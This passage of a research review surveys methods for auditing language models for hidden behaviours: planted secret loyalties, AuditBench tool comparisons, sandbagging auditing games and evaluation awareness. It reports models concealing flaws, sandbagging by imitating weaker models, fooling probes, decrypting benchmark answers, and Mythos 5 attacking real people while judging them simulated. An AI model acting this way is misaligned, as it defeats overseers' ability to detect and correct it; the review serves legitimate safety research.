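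Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques, each with ten hand-written prompts and three answers per prompt. The simplest was to ask the model outright whom it served. Two others used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, here the start of an admission or of a private planning note, and the model continues. In the fourth, the auditor dropped the chat format and had the model continue an unfinished sentence such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". In the fifth, the auditor let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

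| What the auditor knew | Best result for any technique and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus the politician's name | 17% |
| Both the name and what activates the loyalty | 33% |

The 17% figure represents five of the 30 answers the 7-billion-parameter model gave when asked directly. Auditors who knew only the name succeeded 3–6% of the time, averaged over the five techniques.

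Finding nothing in thirty answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. But Lamerton and Roger also audited four variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. Across all seven models, auditors who did not know the politician collected 3,150 answers without a detection. These answers came from a small set of prompts, so they are weak evidence of what other prompts would have found.

The standard for success was also strict. An AI judge was to count an answer only if it revealed the politician, the activating condition and the harmful encouragement. This strictness was justified because models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions. Even so, Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of the 106 answers the judge had flagged. They could do this because they knew the real loyalty, which a real auditor would not. However, a model that kept naming the right politician with the wrong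 condition would have scored zero, even though it would have given a real auditor a useful lead.

The narrow trigger doesn't fully explain the failures. One variant was trained on examples of when to act but none of when to refuse. It encouraged extreme action in 19% of conversations about other politicians, and in 39% of those where the action would have hurt the politician it was supposed to serve. The fixed techniques still found nothing in this model until the auditor knew that politician's name. A more likely explanation is that most of these techniques involve asking the model about its loyalty, when the surest sign would be how it responds to the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

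Petri can simulate such a user. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each trained model at each level of auditor knowledge, and did the same for the three original Qwen models as a baseline. Unless the auditor knew both the politician and the activating condition, the trained models' scores were largely indistinguishable from the baseline. The condition also required the situation to look real and not like a researcher's test, which made the auditor's task harder.

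Given full details of the loyalty, Petri triggered it in 40–50% of audits of the three main models, according to people who read the transcripts. But the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its audits because it went along with extreme requests. An auditor without this baseline could easily have flagged the wrong model as loyal. Swapping in other politicians was a better test. On the 7-billion-parameter model, three of Petri's four scores were clearly higher for the politician the model was loyal to than for four substitutes.

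An auditor who knew neither the politician nor the condition could in principle test every combination. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 audits per pair, that would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search too expensive. A well-funded auditor could perhaps afford it, since it is only about ten times the number of conversations in the sabotage game. It would be harder to ensure that the right condition was among the 20.

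The loyalty was much easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set were. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them taught it. When only one in 32 did, three got the highest rating, and one of them taught the loyalty, which would be enough to start an investigation. The conversations that taught the loyalty were openly harmful, though, and Lamerton and Roger warn that this check might miss subtler training data.

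Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box method on the same models. Their experiments therefore support outside-the-box access over queries, but do not show whether a probe would have found the loyalty. The loyalty was fragile. When they mixed the harmful conversations with more ordinary ones, the resulting models still showed it in 56–65% of suitable conversations from the test set, but Petri, given full information about the loyalty, triggered it in only 3 of 60 audits. A behaviour so hard to trigger deliberately would probably also do less harm in use.

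### What better tools add

Sheshadri and colleagues kept the auditor's knowledge fixed and varied the tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others depend on context, such as giving only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

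Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned it from chat transcripts in which the assistant behaved that way, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown it. Many of these models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder method used rewritten answers that left out the admission, and the stronger one also included the original admissions as examples of what to avoid.

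The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did no better with prefilling, continuing raw text or having the model write the user's next message (34.5–35.0%). When a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs for these same techniques and returned all the answers together, success rose to 58.0% for raw text, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for prefilling.

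None of the five white-box tools did as well. They included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and steering, which shifts the activations in a chosen direction. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts and received the same milder training, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty performed worst, reducing the overall rate to 22.3%.

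The way Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training. On these hardest models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

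On the models that had learned from documents, the raw-text tool found the behaviour in 83–87% of investigations, probably because continuing raw text closely resembles what those models did in training. A flaw that arises by accident would rarely be described in 40,000 training documents, so the 58.0% for raw text is higher than the tool would achieve in other settings.

### Why useful evidence went to waste

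The agent often failed to use good evidence that its tools produced. It never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where that was available. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway. These failures explain why the same techniques helped so much more once a second model took over varying the inputs.

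Other tools distracted the agent. Before some investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on the model with its 106 default test scenarios and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most striking conversations. Many of the scenarios tempt a model to commit sabotage when the stakes are high, but few of the 14 planted behaviours are related to this. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of them asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

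Petri's scenarios did help agents detect some behaviours. In 41 of 64 investigations, agents with the summaries noticed that the model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for plain chat. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for plain chat. An auditor who relies on a standard set of scenarios inherits its designers' ideas about what might go wrong. Steering models towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the models admitted to faults they did not have and the agents then investigated those faults.

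The agent also struggled to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The agent misread black-box evidence too. Another model became increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on, and although Petri's summaries described this, the agent took it for sycophancy.

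When the agent did follow up the evidence, its success could depend on a single tool. Agents with plain chat rarely noticed that a model praised Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. When the second AI model supplied varied situations and had the target write the user's next message, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of the models with milder training.

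These failures reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as much as those of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent might well benefit more from the white-box tools, whose raw output was so long and noisy that the researchers had to filter it before the agent could use it.

### Which tools an outsider could use

Sheshadri and colleagues label prefilling and raw text completion as black-box because neither requires looking inside the model. But both require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Users of ordinary chat products do not have this control.

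Programming interfaces vary in what they accept. Sheshadri and colleagues compare their plain chat tools to what most such interfaces offer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes completing a user's message as a non-standard form of access. An outsider can use all of these techniques on a model with public weights, but then also has white-box access. The provider of a closed model decides which techniques an outsider can use. An auditor who can only chat should therefore expect a result closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

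That may be too pessimistic, since an outsider could also have a second AI model write 100 varied chat messages. AuditBench has no tool that does this with ordinary messages, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the unusual formats and how much from trying many inputs. Both probably mattered, because the formats achieved nothing without varied inputs, and an ordinary answer would have been unlikely to reveal which users the model predicted.

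### Extracting secrets, setting by setting

Cywiński and colleagues studied the unusual formats more closely, with models they trained to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. One group hinted at a secret word without ever writing it. Another followed instructions in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but would not decode them for the user. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, or in other versions a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

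The auditor was a small language model that was told what sort of secret to look for. It received one answer to a direct question about the secret, sometimes with the output of one other technique. The table shows how often it correctly guessed the word or the gender. For the encoded instruction, the table shows how closely the best of five guesses matched the instruction, from 0 to 100%.

| Secret | Answer alone | Best black-box technique | Best white-box technique |
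|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction | 13% | 97% | 52% |
| The user's gender | 50% | 98% | 87% |

In each setting the best black-box technique was to let the model complete a user's message that had begun to reveal the secret. Prefilling the assistant's answer did almost as well. Neither worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one word. The auditor did noticeably better when asking for the word in another language.

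White-box techniques have less evidence of the secret to detect when a model refuses a direct question, because the model can refuse without using the secret. They did much better on ordinary requests. When the auditor asked for a hint, reading the activations raised its success rate at identifying the secret word from 42% to 85%. On ordinary questions, it raised the success rate at identifying the user's gender from 52% to 85%. Cywiński and colleagues did not try the black-box techniques on these requests, so their results don't show that black-box techniques are better in general.

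Small changes in the set-up can also greatly affect the results. In an earlier study of secret words by much the same team, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), prefilling revealed the word in 15% of models at the start of a conversation and in 70% after three rounds of the guessing game. But a second language model guessed the word for 95% of the models within ten tries just by reading the hints, so no special technique was necessary. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might also uncover the newer secrets through conversation alone.

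### Retraining instead of searching for the right prompt

An auditor can also look for a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrain the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but change only a random share of the adjustable parameters, usually 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it everywhere, whereas a model without it has to learn it from scratch.

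The method scores how strongly the model's answers show the behaviour after this limited training. It divides this score by the one the same model reaches when training can change all the adjustable parameters. A ratio near 1 means the limited training was enough. The auditor compares the ratio with that of a different model, or with the same model's ratio for an unrelated behaviour.

Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Five prefilling attacks and five attacks that asked the model to play someone other than an assistant failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Retraining 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs. The retrained share must be large enough for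 a model to learn something, but small enough that both models don't learn the behaviour equally well.

Kane and colleagues then told seven AuditBench models apart from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. All seven had learned the behaviour from transcripts and had the stronger training against admitting it, the combination that Sheshadri and colleagues found hardest to audit. But these models were smaller, and Kane and colleagues had picked ones that showed their behaviour clearly. The task was also easier because the auditor had to confirm a suspicion rather than come up with one.

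The final tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. Training had to change 15–25% of its parameters for it to show this as strongly as after full training, and two other models could not match their own full-training scores with so few parameters changed. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After training on 5% of the parameters, its ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to find in it.

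The main limitation is that the auditor needs examples of the suspected behaviour. To use the method on one of Lamerton and Roger's models, an auditor would first have to think of testing for a secret loyalty, and might need separate examples for each politician. A positive result also doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues don't report how often the method misses a behaviour or wrongly detects one, and they don't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

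The method currently needs access to the weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could offer it through the services that already let customers fine-tune closed models. An outsider could then use it without seeing the weights, although this would still not be a black-box audit under some of the definitions of access described earlier.

### From planted flaws to real ones

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore can't show how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. Liu and Yang (2026) measured this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, though not on chatbots. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients.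 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 through queries alone, without being told that any flaws had been planted.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that a program could not find in the model at all.

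These models were far easier to audit than a chatbot. Each took 25 inputs about a patient and returned an exact number, so the auditor could change one input at a time and see the effect. Liu and Yang had planted three kinds of flaw, and a script they wrote to look for those kinds found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra had access to the weights of two models, which barely improved its descriptions of them. Queries can be enough when a system has few inputs and the flaw affects a fair share of cases.

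In language models, a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Developers usually train a model on very varied material, but researchers often plant a flaw through brief, narrow training, which can leave obvious traces in the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in an earlier draft of their study, where white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. They corrected it by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain many of their models because an error in the training data had taught some of them to invent replies from the user, a habit unrelated to the planted behaviour.

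A planted flaw can also be harder to find, because researchers have usually trained the model to conceal it. Natural flaws need not involve such training. Gemma's distress, for example, appears without a secret trigger once a conversation has gone on long enough. The models trained more strongly against admitting their flaws are probably a better guide to deliberate concealment than to ordinary mistakes.

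For these reasons, the 35.5% and the 22.2% do not estimate the chance that an audit of a commercial model would succeed. They depend on which 14 behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues chose, and a list with more behaviours like flattery would have produced higher figures. Comparisons between tools are more informative, but their results also changed with how the researchers trained the models. A tool that fails on many different planted flaws deserves little trust, but one that succeeds on a single type may only have detected traces of how the researchers planted that flaw.

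Tests on known natural flaws avoid these problems, but they leave out any flaw that prompting has never revealed. Kane and colleagues could check their results for Gemma and Qwen only because other researchers had already used prompting to find the distress and the false claims about running code. Planted flaws are still the only way to test whether an auditor can find something that ordinary queries miss.

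## Models that behave differently when tested

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. An auditor who queries a model assumes that its behaviour in the test is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. This assumption can fail when users send inputs that the auditor never tried, which is the case Srivastava's theorems describe. It can also fail when the auditor's inputs look much like users' inputs, because the model may pick up signs that an auditor wrote the test.

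A model that recognises a test could make itself look safer than it is by misleading the auditor about its abilities or its conduct. It could sandbag, which means performing below its real ability, for example by giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous chemistry. It could also follow a rule that it would break for a real user.

### An auditing game about hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can catch sandbagging. Two teams of three to four people competed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. The red team made five models and chose the test tasks, which were reasoning puzzles, programming, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. It trained two of the models to do badly unless the input contained a password. The password let the red team prove that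 the ability was still there. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task.

The other three models were harmless decoys, which could score at most five points below the models they came from. The red team could also give any model odd behaviors to confuse the auditors.

The auditors, or blue team, had the weights and could see and change every input, but they didn't know how the red team had made the models. They could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but not with the other four models, since a real auditor would usually have only one model to examine. In phase one they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In phase two they had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models.

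To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each decoy. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The auditors lost both phases. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
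| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Decoy that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Decoy that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Decoy that looked larger than it was | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the auditors were right only about Oak. They accused all three decoys and wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Even the verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its answers to the reasoning puzzles (92%), where it wasn't sandbagging, and less suspicious of the hacking challenges (75%), where it was.

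With retraining, the auditors corrected their verdicts on Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, leaving them with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities to improve their chances of winning, so the table shows their verdicts more reliably than their confidence.

### Why the outputs gave so little away

The auditors based most of their phase-one verdicts on transcripts and prompts, which require only queries. These methods had worked fairly well in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models. The auditors identified one of the two sandbaggers from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other through prompts, and accused none of the decoys. But the sandbaggers in the trial had learned from a model following instructions to do badly, and some of their mistakes were obviously deliberate.

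For the final game, the red team created Cedar by training Llama 3.3 70B to copy the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gives to each possible next word. One puzzle asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, a couch and four chairs. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and answered 8 without it, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 6. Both wrong answers came from similarly muddled counting. If a sandbagger imitates an honest weak model closely enough, it makes the same sort of mistakes about as often, so its transcripts contain nothing suspicious.

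The one remaining clue was size, because a model with 70 billion parameters should do better than one with 8 billion. Yew made that clue unreliable because it was a copy of the small trusted model, padded with layers that do nothing. Cedar and Yew both looked like large models with a small model's abilities, and the auditors got both wrong. They found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. But Yew was a copy of the model they were using as their standard of honest behaviour. An AI agent that helped them read transcripts made a similar mistake about Baobab, whose score of 49.9% on the science questions it found suspiciously close to 50%.

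Prompting also misled the auditors. They tried prompts ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, hoping that one would raise a sandbagging model's score more than an honest model's. Cedar improved less than Yew and the trusted model did. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

### What probes and retraining added

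To build the probes, the auditors told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it a true or false statement, and trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two roles. Cedar's "deception" scores were clearly raised in many of the tests, and no other model had such consistently high scores. The auditors' predictions would have been somewhat better if they had trusted the probes.

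They had reasons not to. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. The red team had added these habits because it had seen them set off such probes before, and they did so again. The auditors could see what was causing the false alarms but had no clean way to correct for them. Maple's scores were high only because the auditors had compared them with too few ordinary conversations. The probe didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors discovered this by telling Oak to do badly and checking whether the score rose, which at least kept the probe from misleading them.

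The rules also favoured the probes, because they let the red team train its models to evade the black-box checks it expected but not to evade white-box ones. A dishonest developer could train a model to evade both, so the game doesn't show that probes would still outperform black-box checks in that case.

Retraining was the most effective method. For a given task, the auditors took one correct solution written by a stronger model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar then scored even higher than it did with the password. It already had the ability, so the training probably needed to do little more than stop the imitation. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

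Honest models can also improve after one demonstration, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the demonstrated game. The size of the gain also doesn't show how much ability a model was hiding, since Oak's password unlocked only 13 of the 35 points.

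An auditor who only wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous doesn't need to decide whether it was sandbagging, because they can retrain it first and measure it afterwards. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the same research, gives two reasons why retraining isn't enough. It is worth knowing that a model sandbags because it may deceive in other ways too, and for messy, open-ended tasks it can be hard to write a perfect demonstration to train on. Outside testers also often lack the access they would need to retrain a model.

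The game involved one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the trial, so it can't provide a general detection rate. As with other flaws, sandbagging that nobody planted might be easier or harder to catch than the planted kind. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so its models didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist retraining better than a password-locked model does.

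### Traces of concealment in larger models

The auditors in that game knew which abilities to test. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) ask in *Seamless Deception* whether a query-only auditor could detect concealment without knowing what the model is hiding. They made models feign ignorance of one topic, such as athletes or wars, and then had them write short stories unrelated to it. A small language model learned to distinguish these stories from those written by honest models.

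The classifier's accuracy depended on how the researchers had produced the concealment. When they had trained it into the model, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time, even for models and topics not in its training data. The training had made the stories less fluent and more repetitive. When the concealment came only from an instruction in the prompt, accuracy was at most 73% even with examples from the audited model, and without such examples the classifier usually failed. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did no better than chance even with them. In a family of Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, instructed concealment was harder to detect in larger models, while trained concealment was detectable at every size.

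Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, but the lack of traces may show only that these models follow narrow instructions precisely. An instruction to hide what one knows about athletes has no bearing on most short stories, so a capable model will follow it without changing anything else. The experiments do show that an auditor can't expect to find concealment in one area by reading a large model's answers in another.

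Ashok and colleagues propose that developers release model weights so that auditors can query a model without any hidden prompt. But an auditor who controls the whole prompt, or has reliable assurance about what it contains, can rule out a hidden instruction without inspecting the weights.

Trained concealment may also not always be easy to detect. The training methods in this study damaged the models' writing, whereas Cedar learned to underperform by imitating a coherent smaller model. Cedar might well lack the trace that the story classifier relied on, though nobody has reported trying the classifier on it.

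### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Researchers had made all of these models hide something, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, arises without anyone deliberately creating it. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to answer questions and came across a note saying that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of its knowledge. In up to 33% of the runs of one version of this test, the model's reasoning (the text it writes for itself before it answers) mentioned that this was a test.

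That figure is a lower bound, since a model can notice something without writing it down. Models that didn't write out their reasoning mentioned a test in at most 1% of cases, which is weak evidence of what they had noticed. When Apollo Research showed Sonnet 3.7 a finished transcript and asked why the conversation had taken place, it almost always identified a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But this question encourages the model to think about the conversation's purpose, which it might not have done on its own. The answers also changed with small differences in the transcript's formatting.

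Ordinary training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a stage of its o3 model's training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 openly said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. This kind of training rewards a model for satisfying a grader, so a habit of working out how it will be graded may help it with almost any task.

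More recent figures are higher on some measures and lower on others, partly because they count different things. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results from the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the model before it, but it said it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who counted only the model's statements would have concluded that awareness was falling.

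Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The drop could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic's figure is measured. A reviewer with access to the model's internals reads each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Transcripts count if they score 6 or more, which requires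 signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this influenced a real choice. A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The 96% also can't be compared with Sonnet 3.7's 33% to show a trend, because the tests and definitions were different.

### When recognition changes behaviour

Auditors need to know whether a model would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, studied this by editing o3's written reasoning and letting the model continue. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages in another experiment lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that such passages reduce covert misbehaviour. It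 also suggests that the ordinary test result made o3 look much better than it was, though the model may still have suspected a test after the passages were removed.

Auditors can run a simpler version with queries alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The method is also limited because an auditor can tell a model that it is being tested but can't easily convince it that it isn't. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the added line, the real effect is larger than the one measured.

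Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its results improved substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and worsened substantially when it was told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

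These results may be compatible with peralice's. The line about a benchmark that measures behaviour tells the model both that it is being tested and what the test is for. If the model's behaviour depends on what it infers about the purpose, a test with an obvious purpose will make the model look better than it is, and a confusing one may make it look worse. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the gap this explains, since test situations never exactly match real use and the tests may have been harder.

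Recognising a test can also lead a model to cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of web searching and decrypted the answers, so its score partly measured something other than searching. In OpenAI's study of o3, awareness accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In many of the alignment tests, misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased during training, even as o3 increasingly reasoned about how it might be graded.

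One of OpenAI's scenarios tested whether o3 would falsify records. Between the end of capability training and release, misbehaviour in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. o3 may have learned to behave well for its own sake, or it may have learned to keep such reasoning out of its written thoughts. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

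A model's belief that it is being tested can also be wrong, or can poorly explain what it did. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

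Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Better results in the same kind of test fit either explanation. cheema makes the same complaint about the 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports how often awareness influenced a choice, but offers little or no estimate of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results in the system card.

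### Reading and steering recognition inside the model

If models increasingly notice tests without saying so, researchers can look for that recognition in the models' activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They gave the model pairs of texts that asked whether it knew it was being evaluated and differed only in the final answer, "yes" or "no". The average difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction that should correspond to being in a test. They scored each new prompt by measuring how far its activations pointed in that direction.

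The probe scored an AUC of 0.816 on a separate set of prompts from tests and from real use, where chance would be 0.5 and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584. It classified most of the prompts in several existing deception tests as test-like, including all of those in a test about insider trading and 94% of those in a test about sandbagging. In a test with shorter and more realistic situations, it classified only 37% of the prompts as test-like.

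An auditor could use such scores to find and rewrite the least convincing tests, then run the improved tests alongside ordinary queries. But the probe may partly detect style. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts it scored as test-like often had more formatting, and that it sometimes misclassified real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. They also didn't check whether the model behaved differently when the score was high.

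Anthropic has used related methods on its own models. In Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites these figures as an example of what outside evaluators miss. If the figures are right, an auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of the cases. But they depend on how well the tools work, and nobody knows the true rate.

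Steering can test whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. The researcher repeats the test while suppressing the direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and checks whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. This supports the suspicion that awareness of the test had made the models look better. However, suppressing the direction may also affect something else, such as the model's general caution. To rule that out, a researcher would have to show that equally large changes in unrelated directions don't have the same effect. Even then, the model might recognise the test in a way that the chosen direction doesn't capture.

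Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need much deeper access. It asks for the model's unedited reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with weaker safety training, and the activations. It also says that companies that use steering to reduce a model's awareness of being tested should offer outsiders an equivalent. It wants outsiders to have whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research has an interest here, since it tests models for the leading companies, but this last demand seems reasonable. If a company reports that its model behaves well even with awareness suppressed, outsiders can't check that by querying the ordinary version.

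The argument goes too far in requiring evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from merely telling models they were being tested, and Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to peralice's line. Apollo Research's strongest evidence, the experiment with o3, required reading and editing the model's written reasoning, but not access to its weights or activations. Activations may be harder to manipulate through training than outputs are, as Apollo Research also argues, but in the sandbagging game a habit of using double negatives was enough to make a harmless model look deceptive to a probe.

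### Tests built from real use

Another approach is to make the test so similar to real use that a model has little to recognise it by. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with the simulation mentioned earlier. The researchers take a random sample of conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for various kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. In the simulation, models showed signs of awareness that they were being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

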